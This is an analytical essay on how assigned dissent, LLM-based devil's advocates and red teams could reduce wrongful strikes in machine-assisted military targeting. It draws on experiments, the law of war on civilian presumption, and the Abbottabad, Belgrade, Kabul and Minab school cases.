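A fall in wrongful approvals does not by itself show that a challenge improved officers' judgment. In the earlier invented example, 450 of the 600 nominations are correct and 150 are wrongful. If officers approve 90 percent of both kinds, they approve 405 correct and 135 wrongful targets. A program that objects to every nomination might make them approve only 70 percent of both, or 315 correct and 105 wrongful targets. That is 30 fewer wrongful approvals, but a quarter of the approved targets are still wrongful. If the objections instead helped officers tell the two kinds apart, they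 might approve 360 correct and 60 wrongful targets. The total would again be 420, but only one in seven would be wrongful.

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to targeting. Small groups recruited online read profiles of real American defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each participant made a prediction alone, saw a prediction from a program called RiskComp, discussed the case with the group and then gave a final answer. The researchers had deliberately excluded Black defendants with few previous offences from RiskComp's training data. The program was right in 66 percent of cases overall, but in only 48 percent of cases involving such defendants.

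Some groups also had a devil's advocate, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. It objected either to RiskComp's prediction or to the majority's opinion, and it either asked critical questions at the start or took part throughout the discussion. The results were:

- Arguing with the majority did not significantly change how well groups used RiskComp's advice.
- Arguing with RiskComp throughout the discussion made groups significantly better at judging when to rely on it, mainly in the kinds of cases it had trained on.
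- Questioning RiskComp only at the start slightly reduced the rejection of correct advice, mainly in the unfamiliar cases, but the statistical evidence for this was weak.

Encouragingly, objecting to the software did not simply teach people to reject it. But the interactive advocate's benefit was least clear for the defendants on whom RiskComp performed worst. The groups may have had no way to tell that these defendants were unusual for the program, and the advocate had no special knowledge of the gap in the training data either. A devil's advocate that can reason only about the case at hand will have trouble finding a fault in how the software was built.

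Groups that argued with the interactive objector made the best decisions but rated their own performance and teamwork the lowest. The managers in 1989 also liked their decisions less after structured conflict. Asking officers whether an automated objector is useful might therefore mislead an armed force, which would have to measure the quality of their decisions instead.

A program can also object selectively. In the last experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a small language model helped people answer test questions. With one group, it gave reasons against its own answer when a person's trust in it was high and reasons for the answer when trust was low. Among people with high trust, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 56.4 to 42.4 percent. Among people with low trust, rejection of right answers fell from 65.1 to 44.4 percent. The experiment had only 30 people per condition, and the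 drop in accepted wrong answers does not show how many right answers the high-trust users rejected after hearing the case against them.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) describes a more elaborate method. The researchers used records of how people had reacted to pieces of a language model's analysis to predict which pieces would help the next person, and showed only those. This significantly raised accuracy and reduced over-reliance compared with other ways of presenting the analysis. These two experiments suggest that a program which chooses when to object may do better than one that always objects, but neither compared selective objection with a human devil's advocate.

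An automated objector may also help junior people speak. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), groups whose members had unequal power used a language model as devil's advocate, and one junior member said afterwards that "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But the effect on decisions was subtle, and another junior member doubted that the extra effort was worth it if the outcome stayed the same. In 1973, Lieutenant Siman-Tov's superior blocked his paper, and a program in the meeting would not have solved that problem. Such a program might help a sergeant who has noticed something odd about a target and is unsure whether to mention it.

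### Applying the results to targeting

Hardly any participants in these experiments did work like that of a targeting cell. Students and online volunteers are often a reasonable stand-in for professionals, but experience can change how people treat advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers judged tutoring tasks with AI suggestions. When they saw only the AI's label, tutors were wrong in 21 percent of the cases the AI got right, compared with 13 percent for online workers. The difference disappeared when the AI explained its reasoning in text. Experienced targeting officers might likewise resist a machine's nominations, and its objections, more than volunteers do.

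The stakes also differ, and it is hard to say whether this makes officers more or less careful than volunteers in an experiment. An officer who could kill a family has far more reason to be careful than a volunteer earning a small bonus, but may also fear letting a rocket crew escape and have a commander waiting for an answer.

The order of events matters more than either of these differences. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, people made their own prediction before they saw the software's. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a test of ways to improve reliance on language models, used the same order because showing the advice together with the question can produce artificially high over-reliance. In machine nomination the advice comes first, because the software's score is the reason anyone opens the file on that person or building, so the setting that the researchers avoided as artificial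 is normal in targeting. Officers could still copy the experiments by having one analyst judge the raw intelligence on some nominations without seeing the score, though this would take more of analysts' time.

Each decision in these experiments also got far more attention than a target on a long list would. Groups discussed one defendant until every member was ready to answer. A program can write objections to every item on a list, but officers who have to read dozens a day may skim them as readily as they skim nominations. The managers in 1989 improved with practice over several decisions, not over hundreds of similar ones.

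The hardest difference to overcome is that the researchers knew the right answers. The data on defendants included who had reoffended, and the British analysts could assume that the captured man had told the truth, because in the story he had taken a truth serum. Researchers could therefore tell good objections from bad ones. The selective method in *From Text to Trust* also needs known answers, because it has to learn which pieces of analysis led people to correct decisions. An armed force that seldom learns whether the people it struck were fighters can't train an objector this way, and could easily train one to agree with whatever its officers approved.

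No published experiment appears to have compared how trained targeting staff judge machine nominations with and without an assigned critic. An armed force could run one on old cases that investigators later resolved, mixing confirmed military targets with confirmed mistakes. It could give officers the file as it stood before the strike, randomly assign each one a human critic, a software critic or no critic, and count both the mistakes they stopped and the correct targets they rejected. The resolved cases would not represent all strikes, since investigators look mostly at those that caused an outcry, but commanders would still learn more about targeting from this experiment than from business games.

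## Does challenge built against missed threats guard against wrongful strikes?

A critic reviewing old target files in an experiment would need to be told which way to argue. The founders of the best-known dissent bodies were concerned with missed threats rather than wrongful strikes. Israel's devil's advocate office, Colby's proposal and the CIA's Red Cell all followed surprise attacks, when the obvious question for analysts was "what if the threat is real?"

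Staff who list a house as a target already believe that it belongs to, say, a rocket unit, so a challenger who argues that it might is agreeing with them. A challenger could prevent a mistake by asking "what if this person or building is civilian?" That means looking for ordinary facts that would explain the ominous ones, such as a nephew who borrowed the phone or a workshop that repairs water pumps. A challenger who fears a missed attack looks instead for ominous facts that analysts explained away.

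### What a lower threshold adds

In an invented example, software screens the 1,000,000 residents of a territory, of whom 30,000 are fighters. Officers are choosing between two thresholds.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fighters nominated | 80% | 90% |
| Share of civilians nominated | 0.3% | 1% |
| Correct nominations | 24,000 | 27,000 |
| Wrongful nominations | 2,910 | 9,700 |
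| Missed fighters | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Precision | 89% | 74% |

The lower threshold finds 3,000 more fighters but adds 6,790 wrongful nominations. The increase is this large because there are 970,000 civilians, even though the software still leaves 99 percent of them off the list.

Because the list still includes all the names from the higher threshold, its overall precision falls only to 74 percent. That figure makes the change look better than it is, since only 31 percent of the 9,790 added names are fighters. Anyone challenging a proposed threshold should therefore ask for the precision of the added names.

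"Fighters" here means people the law allows an attacker to target. In a war against an armed group, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Software that looks for links to the group may nominate many people who are not fighters in this sense, which would make the real figures worse than these.

The lower threshold might do little harm if officers treated the longer list as leads for surveillance and attacked only the people they confirmed as fighters. That depends on how carefully they check each person. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites the disputed +972 Magazine report on Lavender, in which officers described spending about 20 seconds on each nomination, often only to confirm that the target was male. A check like that would remove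 the women from the list but leave almost every wrongly nominated man on it.

### How worst cases push the threshold down

On these figures, an officer should prefer the lower threshold only if he would accept at least 2.3 wrongful nominations to find one more fighter. Worst-case reasoning makes finding that fighter seem more valuable. A devil's advocate who had studied 1973 and 2023 might ask what happens if one of the 6,000 missed fighters leads a raid next month, which is a fair question because nobody can rule it out.

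The same question can be raised against any threshold. At the lower one, the list still omits 3,000 fighters, any of whom could lead the raid. This reasoning would justify lowering the threshold until the list includes nearly everyone.

The risk of blame also encourages a lower threshold. If someone who scored just under the threshold led a raid, investigators would find the score on file and ask who had set the threshold. But a civilian killed because the threshold was too low may remain in the records as a fighter.

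### The legal rules on verification and doubt

The law of war pushes the other way. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military. Queguiner, in a 2006 inventory of an attacker's duties, relied on Article 57 as a primary source. Two other articles deal with doubt:

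- Article 50(1) covers people. In case of doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian".
- Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. Vehicles and communications equipment get no such presumption.

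If the staff know only that a man's score falls between the two thresholds, there is a 31 percent chance that he is a fighter, which is surely a case of doubt. They can't tell the 3,000 fighters in this group from the 6,790 civilians, so the rule protects all of them until further evidence separates them.

What counts as feasible also changes as armies find new ways to gather and combine information, according to *To Shoot, or Not to Shoot* (2023), a post on Articles of War, a law blog published at West Point. If software can search a man's records for links to a rocket unit, it can probably search them for signs that he is a nurse. An army that automates only the first search will find it hard to argue that the second was not feasible.

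Even at the higher threshold, 11 percent of the names are wrong. The treaty does not state how much doubt is enough. *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023), by West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, collects several governments' readings. Britain applies the rule only to "substantial doubt". Norway's manual weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking, which again allows worst-case reasoning.

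Nasu and Watts also quote Bill Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, who thinks that an object's dubious character may be reason enough to attack it when the alternative is a surprise attack. This makes sense for a sentry who sees a van speeding towards his gate, but it is much less convincing for a list compiled from phone records, because the staff can usually keep watching the people on it. Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot use lack of time as an excuse when its chosen AI method leaves too little time for verification, and an army that adopted the software to go faster would find this hard to answer.

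These rules do not bind every army as treaty law. *Sources, Scope and Application of the Law on Legitimate Targets* notes that Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol. Their obligations therefore depend on customary law, which arises from what states do because they believe the law requires it. Human Rights Watch cites the ICRC's study of customary law for the duty to verify, but Nasu and Watts call the status of the rule on doubt unsettled. They note that the study does not list it as a rule, although its commentary is sympathetic to it.

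### The 2023 change to the US manual

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Its drafters thought a presumption would require more certainty than war allows and would tempt fighters to hide among civilians. Three critics objected in 2016, as one of them recalls in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023).

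The Pentagon reversed its position on 31 July 2023. Under the new section 5.4.3.2, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. New section 5.5.3 covers feasible precautions to verify targets. The department's press release, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, also states that the law lets commanders act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. Caroline Krass, the Pentagon's top lawyer, cautioned in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the manual gives the department's view and not necessarily the whole government's.

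As written, the new presumption is broader than the treaty's. Nasu and Watts object that the treaty rule applies only when there is doubt, whereas the American version seems to be a starting point for every attack. They doubt that soldiers in combat can apply it. Their concern is reasonable for a patrol under fire, but a staff drawing up a list from software scores doesn't face that difficulty. In the example, a resident nobody knows anything about has a 97 percent chance of being a civilian, so presuming civilian status is also the best guess.

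A stronger complaint is that nobody has told officers how much evidence overcomes the presumption. A former military lawyer makes it in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (Articles of War, 2023), arguing that doubt "almost always exists in targeting operations". Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, also found that the changes create confusion about how to implement them. If a commander can't say how much evidence is enough, whoever sets the threshold decides for him, perhaps without a lawyer present.

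Policy can also loosen targeting while the manual stays the same. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed a directive that eased limits on air strikes and widened the range of people US forces may target, so that they no longer concentrate on the leaders of terrorist groups, The Hill reported. Ordinary members are harder to identify than well-known leaders, so a wider category probably means more doubtful cases. The unpublished US targeting doctrine of April 2026 includes new material on reducing civilian harm, but its drafters also expect AI to "increase the tempo of operations", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

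### Evidence that dissenters can argue against a threat

A good devil's advocate should be able to challenge the conclusion "this man is a fighter" as easily as "Egypt will not attack". Officials can argue against a finding of threat, as they did in 2002, when the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau both held that evidence of a threat from Iraq's weapons had an innocent, or at least less alarming, explanation.

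The Iraq dissents are a good objection to any claim that dissent bodies can only warn of threats. But nobody had assigned those dissenters to doubt the threat. They doubted it because they knew about centrifuges and rockets. When the US government instead picked outsiders to challenge its estimates, as with Team B, the main group argued for a larger threat. Whoever sets up a challenge chooses its direction, and people who have just lived through a surprise attack will tend to choose a search for missed threats again.

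In a targeting cell, a challenger's knowledge matters as much as their instructions. They would have to know how civilians in the area live, including which families share phones, who works at night, and what a bakery looks like from above during a fuel delivery. Officers who have spent their careers studying an armed group may know little of this.

### The bias of a body that looks only for civilians

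A team asked only to find civilians would also be biased. It could find some doubt about almost any file, and commanders would learn to expect an objection whatever the evidence, as the readers of Aman's devil's advocate may have done in 2023. If the team counted stopped strikes as successes, a threshold so strict that nobody was nominated would look perfect. The shorter list in the example also misses 6,000 fighters, some of whom will go on to kill people.

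The 2015 manual's argument about fighters hiding among civilians applies here too, though less strongly. An enemy can read a published rule and exploit it, but would find it harder to exploit a team that reviews files in private and can change what it looks for.

One team could examine both missed threats and wrongful strikes. It would then have to report the 3,000 extra fighters and the 6,790 extra wrongful nominations in the same paper, so a commander would see both numbers together. The risk is that the team will concentrate on whichever error caused the last scandal, which after a surprise attack would be missed threats.

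It would help for the red team to ask the question that challenges each decision. For a nominated person or building, it would ask only whether the target is civilian, because the nominating staff have already argued that it is not. For people and places the software left off, it would ask whether the threat is real. It would ask both questions about the threshold. The team should give more weight to whether a target is civilian, because the protocol requires an attacker to verify a target before striking and contains no duty to strike a man who may be a fighter. A wrongful killing is also irreversible, whereas the staff can add a man they missed to the list the next week.

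### What Israel's preference for warning signs could mean for targeting

The reforms that Israeli military intelligence has announced since October 2023 favour warning signs over reassuring ones. They do not extend this preference to choosing targets, so any effect on targeting is an inference. It is worth considering because the reforms aim, according to Ynetnews, to give intelligence collectors, analysts and operational commanders a common language, and because the air force's own reforms include creating target banks. Analysts who learn to distrust reassuring signs may bring the habit to the files that go into those banks.

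In a target file, the reassuring signs are the evidence that someone is a civilian. Suppose the man between the two thresholds has carried his phone near a launch site, which is three times as common among fighters as among civilians. He works shifts at a clinic, which is four times as common among civilians as among fighters. If the two facts are independent, an analyst who counts both should put the chance that he is a fighter at 25 percent. An analyst who ignores the clinic work would put it at 57 percent, and might approve a strike on a man who is probably a civilian.

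Other parts of the same reforms could guard against wrongful strikes. Applied to targeting, the emphasis on objective signs of preparation would make a sighting of a man carrying a launcher count for more than his membership of a messaging group. Giving minority assessments more prominence would make an analyst who thinks a building is a school more likely to be heard. Whether analysts adopt these habits or concentrate on missed threats may depend on details such as whether the form they fill in has a compulsory field for evidence that the target is civilian.

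## Have red teams checked targets before a strike?

A red team checked at least one target before US forces attacked it: the compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where they killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, in May 2011. Two other American strikes had no such check. In 1999 an intelligence officer doubted a target in Belgrade, but the strike went ahead and hit the Chinese embassy. In 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, and the official who reviewed it recommended using a red team for similar strikes. As far as is publicly known, people rather than software chose all three targets.

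These cases are well known because they ended in a triumph or a scandal. If a doubter talked a commander out of a strike, there would be no damage to investigate and probably no public announcement, so the public record may understate how often such doubts succeed.

### The compound in Abbottabad

The CIA first told President Barack Obama about the compound on 10 September 2010. Its analysts watched a tall man who walked behind the high walls and never left, but they could not identify him. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013) point out in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that much of the evidence would also have fitted another senior terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

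Officials considered the question in about 40 intelligence reviews. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, several independent analyses estimated the probability that bin Laden was there. Near the end, Obama asked Michael Leiter, director of the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines terrorism intelligence from across the government, to red-team the CIA's case. Admiral William McRaven, who commanded the raid, described the request to CTC Sentinel, a West Point journal.

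The probabilities varied widely. The first four rows below come from journalist Mark Bowden's account of a March 2011 meeting, which Friedman and Zeckhauser quote, and the last row comes from McRaven.

| Source of the estimate | Chance that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| CIA team leader in charge of the hunt | 95% |
| Most people at the meeting | About 80% |
| Michael Morell, a senior CIA official | 60% |
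| The most doubtful people at the meeting | 30 to 40% |
| Leiter's red team, late April | 40 to 60% |

McRaven, speaking ten years later, warned that memories of the period may be blurred. In a 2011 report quoted by the blog emptywheel (2011), Bob Woodward put Leiter's estimate at about 40 percent.

The red team doubted the CIA's case mainly because it did not believe bin Laden would risk having so many visitors, according to the Associated Press (2011). He did take that risk, but his presence does not prove that a 50 percent estimate was bad, any more than one toss of heads proves that a coin is loaded. The objection was useful because it gave the analysts a specific belief to examine, that a man in hiding avoids visitors.

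Obama complained that the numbers gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that the odds were about even. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a spread of estimates need not be confusing, because it always implies a single number. If two advisers say 40 and 80 percent and seem equally credible, the president should act as if the chance were 60 percent. By the same reasoning, Leiter's range amounts to 50 percent.

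They also want analysts to state separately how far an estimate might move if decision-makers waited for more intelligence. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, told Obama roughly this when he said that little more was likely to emerge in the near term. Waiting also risked a long delay, because McRaven expected that rising temperatures, which weaken helicopters at altitude, would soon rule out a raid for about four months.

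McRaven thought the mission was off when he heard Leiter say 40 percent, but Obama ordered it on 29 April. Ben Rhodes, one of Obama's advisers, told Frontline that once officials had accepted that the odds were about even, they turned to the consequences of each option. They could bomb the compound or send in troops. Bombing had an even chance of missing bin Laden while killing the women and children whom analysts had seen there. A raid could also kill the wrong people, but the troops would at least see who was in the house.

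No account credits the red team with this choice. According to Perry's *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*, Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, favoured a raid from the start because al-Qaeda could deny the death if there was no body. Officials also had a motive to stress the long odds, which made the decision look braver. In 2011, a writer for Slate already doubted the "50-50 gamble" because Panetta had said that his analysts put the chance at 60 to 80 percent.

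This decision also received such care because the people making it would have faced the consequences of a mistake. Mullen believed that Obama would have lost the 2012 election if the raid had failed, and Rhodes feared lasting damage to relations with Pakistan. A commander who approves a strike on the wrong house from a list of hundreds seldom faces comparable consequences.

### The officer who doubted the Belgrade target

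On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners meant to hit the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military, about 300 metres away. George Tenet, the CIA director who later created the Red Cell, explained the error to a House committee that July in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

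The CIA, which proposed this target itself, had the directorate's street address but not its coordinates. An intelligence officer worked from three maps, none of which showed the building, and used a technique the US military teaches for locating distant points on land. The technique gives only an approximate position, and the officer chose the wrong building.

Nobody at the CIA's three review meetings on the nomination asked how the officer had located the directorate. The file therefore carried no caution, and reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed that the location was accurate. They checked the coordinates against a database entry from the government's own mapping agency, a comparison that Tenet called circular. Staff also looked for protected sites nearby, but their databases still placed the embassy at its old address, four miles away. Nobody consulted the US officials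 who had visited the new building. Anyone running a key assumptions check would have asked at once how anybody knew where the directorate was.

One CIA analyst, who had no part in the nomination and learned of it by chance, did raise the question. The analyst remembered reading years earlier that the directorate was a block away from the proposed target.

- **4 May:** He telephoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target and said that he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to confirm his doubt.
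- **6 and 7 May:** He left for training without having passed the information on. He did not know that the building was on the target list.
- **Afternoon of 7 May:** Back at his desk, he learned that the strike was due that night. He couldn't reach the same officer, and another officer in Naples told him that the aircraft was already on its way.

The people in Europe say they understood the analyst to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate and was a legitimate target. The New York Times reported a similar account from a Pentagon spokesman, who said the analyst had called the target appropriate but perhaps not the best one. Tenet told the committee that recollections of the call differ. The analyst never suspected that the building was an embassy, and on 4 May he had no reason to think the strike was only three days away.

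He was a sincere dissenter, and in Nemeth's experiment sincere dissenters did better than any assigned advocate. He was right about the location, but his doubt did not stop the strike because he reached only two officers, neither of whom was required to act on it, and no senior manager heard of it. A rule that kept a building off the night's target list while such a doubt was unresolved would probably have prevented the strike. The delay would have done little harm, since the intended target was a headquarters and could not be moved.

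The officials concentrated on fixing the data. Tenet promised faster database updates, reports whenever an embassy moves, and requests to other governments to help locate their buildings in future wars. He also said that the agencies were strengthening their procedures for selecting and validating targets. *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (Hamre, 1999) records a similar pledge from the deputy defense secretary. Accurate databases would have exposed this error, but Tenet's list included no way for an officer outside the process to raise a doubt with someone who could act on it.

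### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a strike cell in Qatar was trying to prevent attacks on the evacuation from Kabul. It had intelligence that the Afghan branch of Islamic State would use a Toyota Corolla in an attack. The cell picked out a car driven by Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker, and followed it as he went about his day, according to Roque, in *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. A drone then killed Ahmadi and nine other people, seven of them children, including three of his own.

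Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike from outside the planners' chain of command. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that his team interviewed 29 people. He found execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, but no breach of the law of war or criminal negligence. The full report is classified. The Intercept (2021) noted that he released only a one-page summary and did not share the specific intelligence, so outsiders can't tell which of Ahmadi's movements misled the cell most.

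During eight hours of tracking, the cell interpreted the driver's actions as hostile because it already believed he was the attacker, CBS News reported from Said's briefing. In an invented example, analysts start out 20 percent sure that they have the right car. They then see six ambiguous acts, such as a stop at an office or a bag going into the boot, and treat each as one and a half times as likely from an attacker as from an innocent driver. After the sixth, they would be 74 percent sure. If innocent drivers do all six just as often as attackers, the correct figure is still 20 percent. Someone who asked how often an ordinary driver would do each of these things could prevent this unwarranted rise in confidence.

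Said recommended putting someone in the strike cell during such fast self-defence strikes to challenge each interpretation by pointing out that activity which could be nefarious "could also be very benign", as quoted in Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*. Of the official recommendations in these cases, his comes closest to a red team that asks whether a target is civilian.

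A red team might have helped in Kabul. Said found that video showed evidence of a child at the scene two minutes before the strike, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. A person watching only for civilians would have had a better chance of noticing it than a crew concentrating on a car. But Said, who had weeks with the data, did not blame the strike cell for missing it, because the cell had only hours. A red team member would have had the same video and the same limited time.

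The experiments on assigned dissent suggest that the crew might also discount objections from someone assigned to object. After eight hours in the same room, a red team member may also come to share the belief that they have the right car. A strike cell could reduce that risk by bringing in a fresh analyst late in the day, showing them the footage without saying what the cell suspects, and asking what the driver seems to be doing.

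When Said presented his findings in November 2021, commanders were still studying how to make the red team routine. There is no clear public record that they did, although the Pentagon later made wider reforms on civilian harm.

### Target vetting as a form of challenge

Target vetting already lets agencies outside the nominating staff object to a target before a strike. The most detailed public rules for vetting are in the 2016 edition of a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, which the Defense Department still listed among its references after December 2019.

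The staff that wants the target sends its file to four agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. It can invite others, such as the State Department, but does not need their votes. Each agency examines nine elements, including the target's location, its function and the sources behind the file, and casts one of four votes:

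- **Concur**, if it agrees with the description of the target.
- **Concur with comments**, if it has found minor errors or has something to add.
- **Nonconcur**, if it disagrees, in which case it must give its reasons.
- **Abstain**, if it has no relevant expertise or intelligence, which it must also state.

An agency votes only on accuracy, and only from the intelligence it produces itself. For example, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency can dispute that a building is a depot based on its images. Concern about the clinic next door is left to validation and does not count towards the vote, although the agency can ask for restrictions on a strike in the comments.

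Even a nonconcur goes on record without stopping the strike. If an agency doesn't answer in time, the Joint Chiefs of Staff don't allow the staff to record an abstention. The staff must tell the commander, or whoever validates the target, that no answer came. This is a stronger rule than Aman's devil's advocate has, because the person deciding learns that a check is missing.

Agencies normally get ten working days to vet about 20 targets, or up to 48 hours if the staff can justify the hurry. Citing "operational necessity" alone is not enough. Vetting is optional, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders not to skip it, because skipping it can raise operational risk. Staff send a target back for a second vote only if its function seems to have changed significantly, or if the intelligence on it is older than the command allows and the target has dropped off the list.

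Vetting would have been only a partial safeguard in Belgrade. Agencies must examine the location and the sources, so somebody should have asked how the officer had found the building. But an agency whose own records contained the same old address could have concurred in good faith, and when several votes rest on one mistaken database, they add little assurance beyond the first. The CIA would also have voted on a target that it had proposed. In Kabul, even expedited vetting would normally have been too slow.

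### Time, independence and the power to halt

The table compares the four checks. The Kabul column describes the red team that Said proposed, since no red team took part in the strike.

| | Abbottabad red team | Belgrade analyst | Proposed Kabul red team | Target vetting (2016 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | A late review, after more than seven months of watching | Three days from first call to strike | Eight hours of tracking | Ten working days, or 48 hours if expedited |
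| Number of targets | 1 | 1 of many hundreds in the campaign | 1 | About 20 per session |
| Independence | Outside the CIA | Inside the CIA, but not involved in the nomination | Inside the strike cell | Agencies outside the nominating staff |
| Access to raw intelligence | Reviewed the CIA's intelligence; extent not public | Found his own evidence, plus maps and satellite photographs | Presumably the same as the strike cell's | Each agency's own intelligence |
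| Power to halt | None; the president decided | None | Not publicly specified | None |

The analyst in the Belgrade case was independent and had access to the evidence, but that was not enough. Leiter had no power to halt the raid either, but he spoke directly to the president before the decision, in a meeting called to weigh the evidence. Most doubters will never get such a hearing, so they need another way to make a commander stop and listen.

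Commanders would accept a power to delay a strike more readily than a veto, and its value would depend on how much harm a delay could do. In Belgrade, waiting another day would have done almost no harm. In Abbottabad, missing the last suitable nights would have meant months of waiting and a growing risk of a leak. In Kabul, if the car had held a bomb, an hour's delay might have killed people at the airport. An armed force could therefore let any vetting agency, or any officer with contrary evidence, suspend a strike on a fixed building for 24 hours. A commander who couldn't wait could still go ahead, but would have to overrule the objection in writing before the aircraft took off.

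## Why did recorded doubts not stop the Minab school strike?

In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noted changes at a site in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The US military had at least six years to act on this, compared with the three days the CIA analyst who doubted the Belgrade target had to get someone to act. The site was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, but US target records still listed it as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, when two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit it on 28 February 2026. It was the first morning of the US and Israeli war against Iran and also, as Hürriyet Daily News notes, the start of the Iranian school week, so the building was full of children.

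The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. Anyone can check the satellite images that show how the site changed, but nearly all the information about what happened inside the US military comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN, the New York Times or the Washington Post. Some of them took part in the investigation, but any of them may have wanted to shift the blame to another office. Early accounts also conflicted. In March one person told the Washington Post that the building was on the target list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

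### How many people died

The counts differ. Straight Arrow News cites counts from Iranian state media and Amnesty International, Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* cites one from the local prosecutor, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites one from a United Nations fact-finding mission.

| Who counted | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
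| Iranian state media | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| Minab prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |

The Tehran Times and a July UN communication also give the figure 168, but for everyone who died, so state media may have reported an early total as a count of children. The three lower counts agree closely, although they may share some sources. Iranian officials gave a total of at least 175 in March, and US senators repeated it in a July letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), writing that, if the reported toll was true, no US military incident since 1991 had killed more civilians.

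### From the first wall to the first missile

In 2013 the school building and the naval base shared a compound. By 2016, Straight Arrow News reports, satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, in the Los Angeles Times, cites a Bloomberg analysis of commercial images that suggests the walls and entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

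The American analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 was reviewing possible future targets in Iran. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, another Bloomberg report, published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst typed the observation into a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official targeting database, and that nobody passed it to commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. The exact wording of the remark is not public, and a note about new walls is much easier to overlook than a note about a school.

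That database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s, and staff often have to enter changes by hand. At least two of the tools analysts use to comment on images have historically not been connected to it. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that MIDB could not meet current needs. Its replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule.

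The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 still treats MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. The same uncorrected entry could therefore put the school on a target list and keep it off the no-strike list, so comparing the two would have shown no conflict. In 1999 the planners of the Belgrade strike also checked a wrong location against a database that contained the same mistake.

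Analysts reviewed the Minab building several more times after 2019, but none of them updated the targeting database. Senator Tim Kaine wrote in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target (Kaine 2026). Each review probably made the entry look more reliable, because the target had passed another check.

Old images are only a partial explanation. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using imagery that had not been updated for seven years, so it would date from about 2019. The wall, the separate entrance and the playground were already visible by then. If the report is right, the reviewers had evidence that the site had changed and either did not look for it or did not recognise it. Checking only that a building still stands at the recorded coordinates does not distinguish a school from a barracks.

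Before the war, analysts tried to refresh the records of Iranian targets but could not get through them all. They began with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed places such as the school largely unverified, according to Aydogan's (2026) summary of a CNN report in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. Aydogan adds that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. That order made sense if the main worry was losing track of a missile launcher, but it relied on fixed buildings not having changed, and a new occupant can make an old record just as wrong. Similar work on several thousand North Korean targets, which began in 2017, took more than a year for the critical ones alone.

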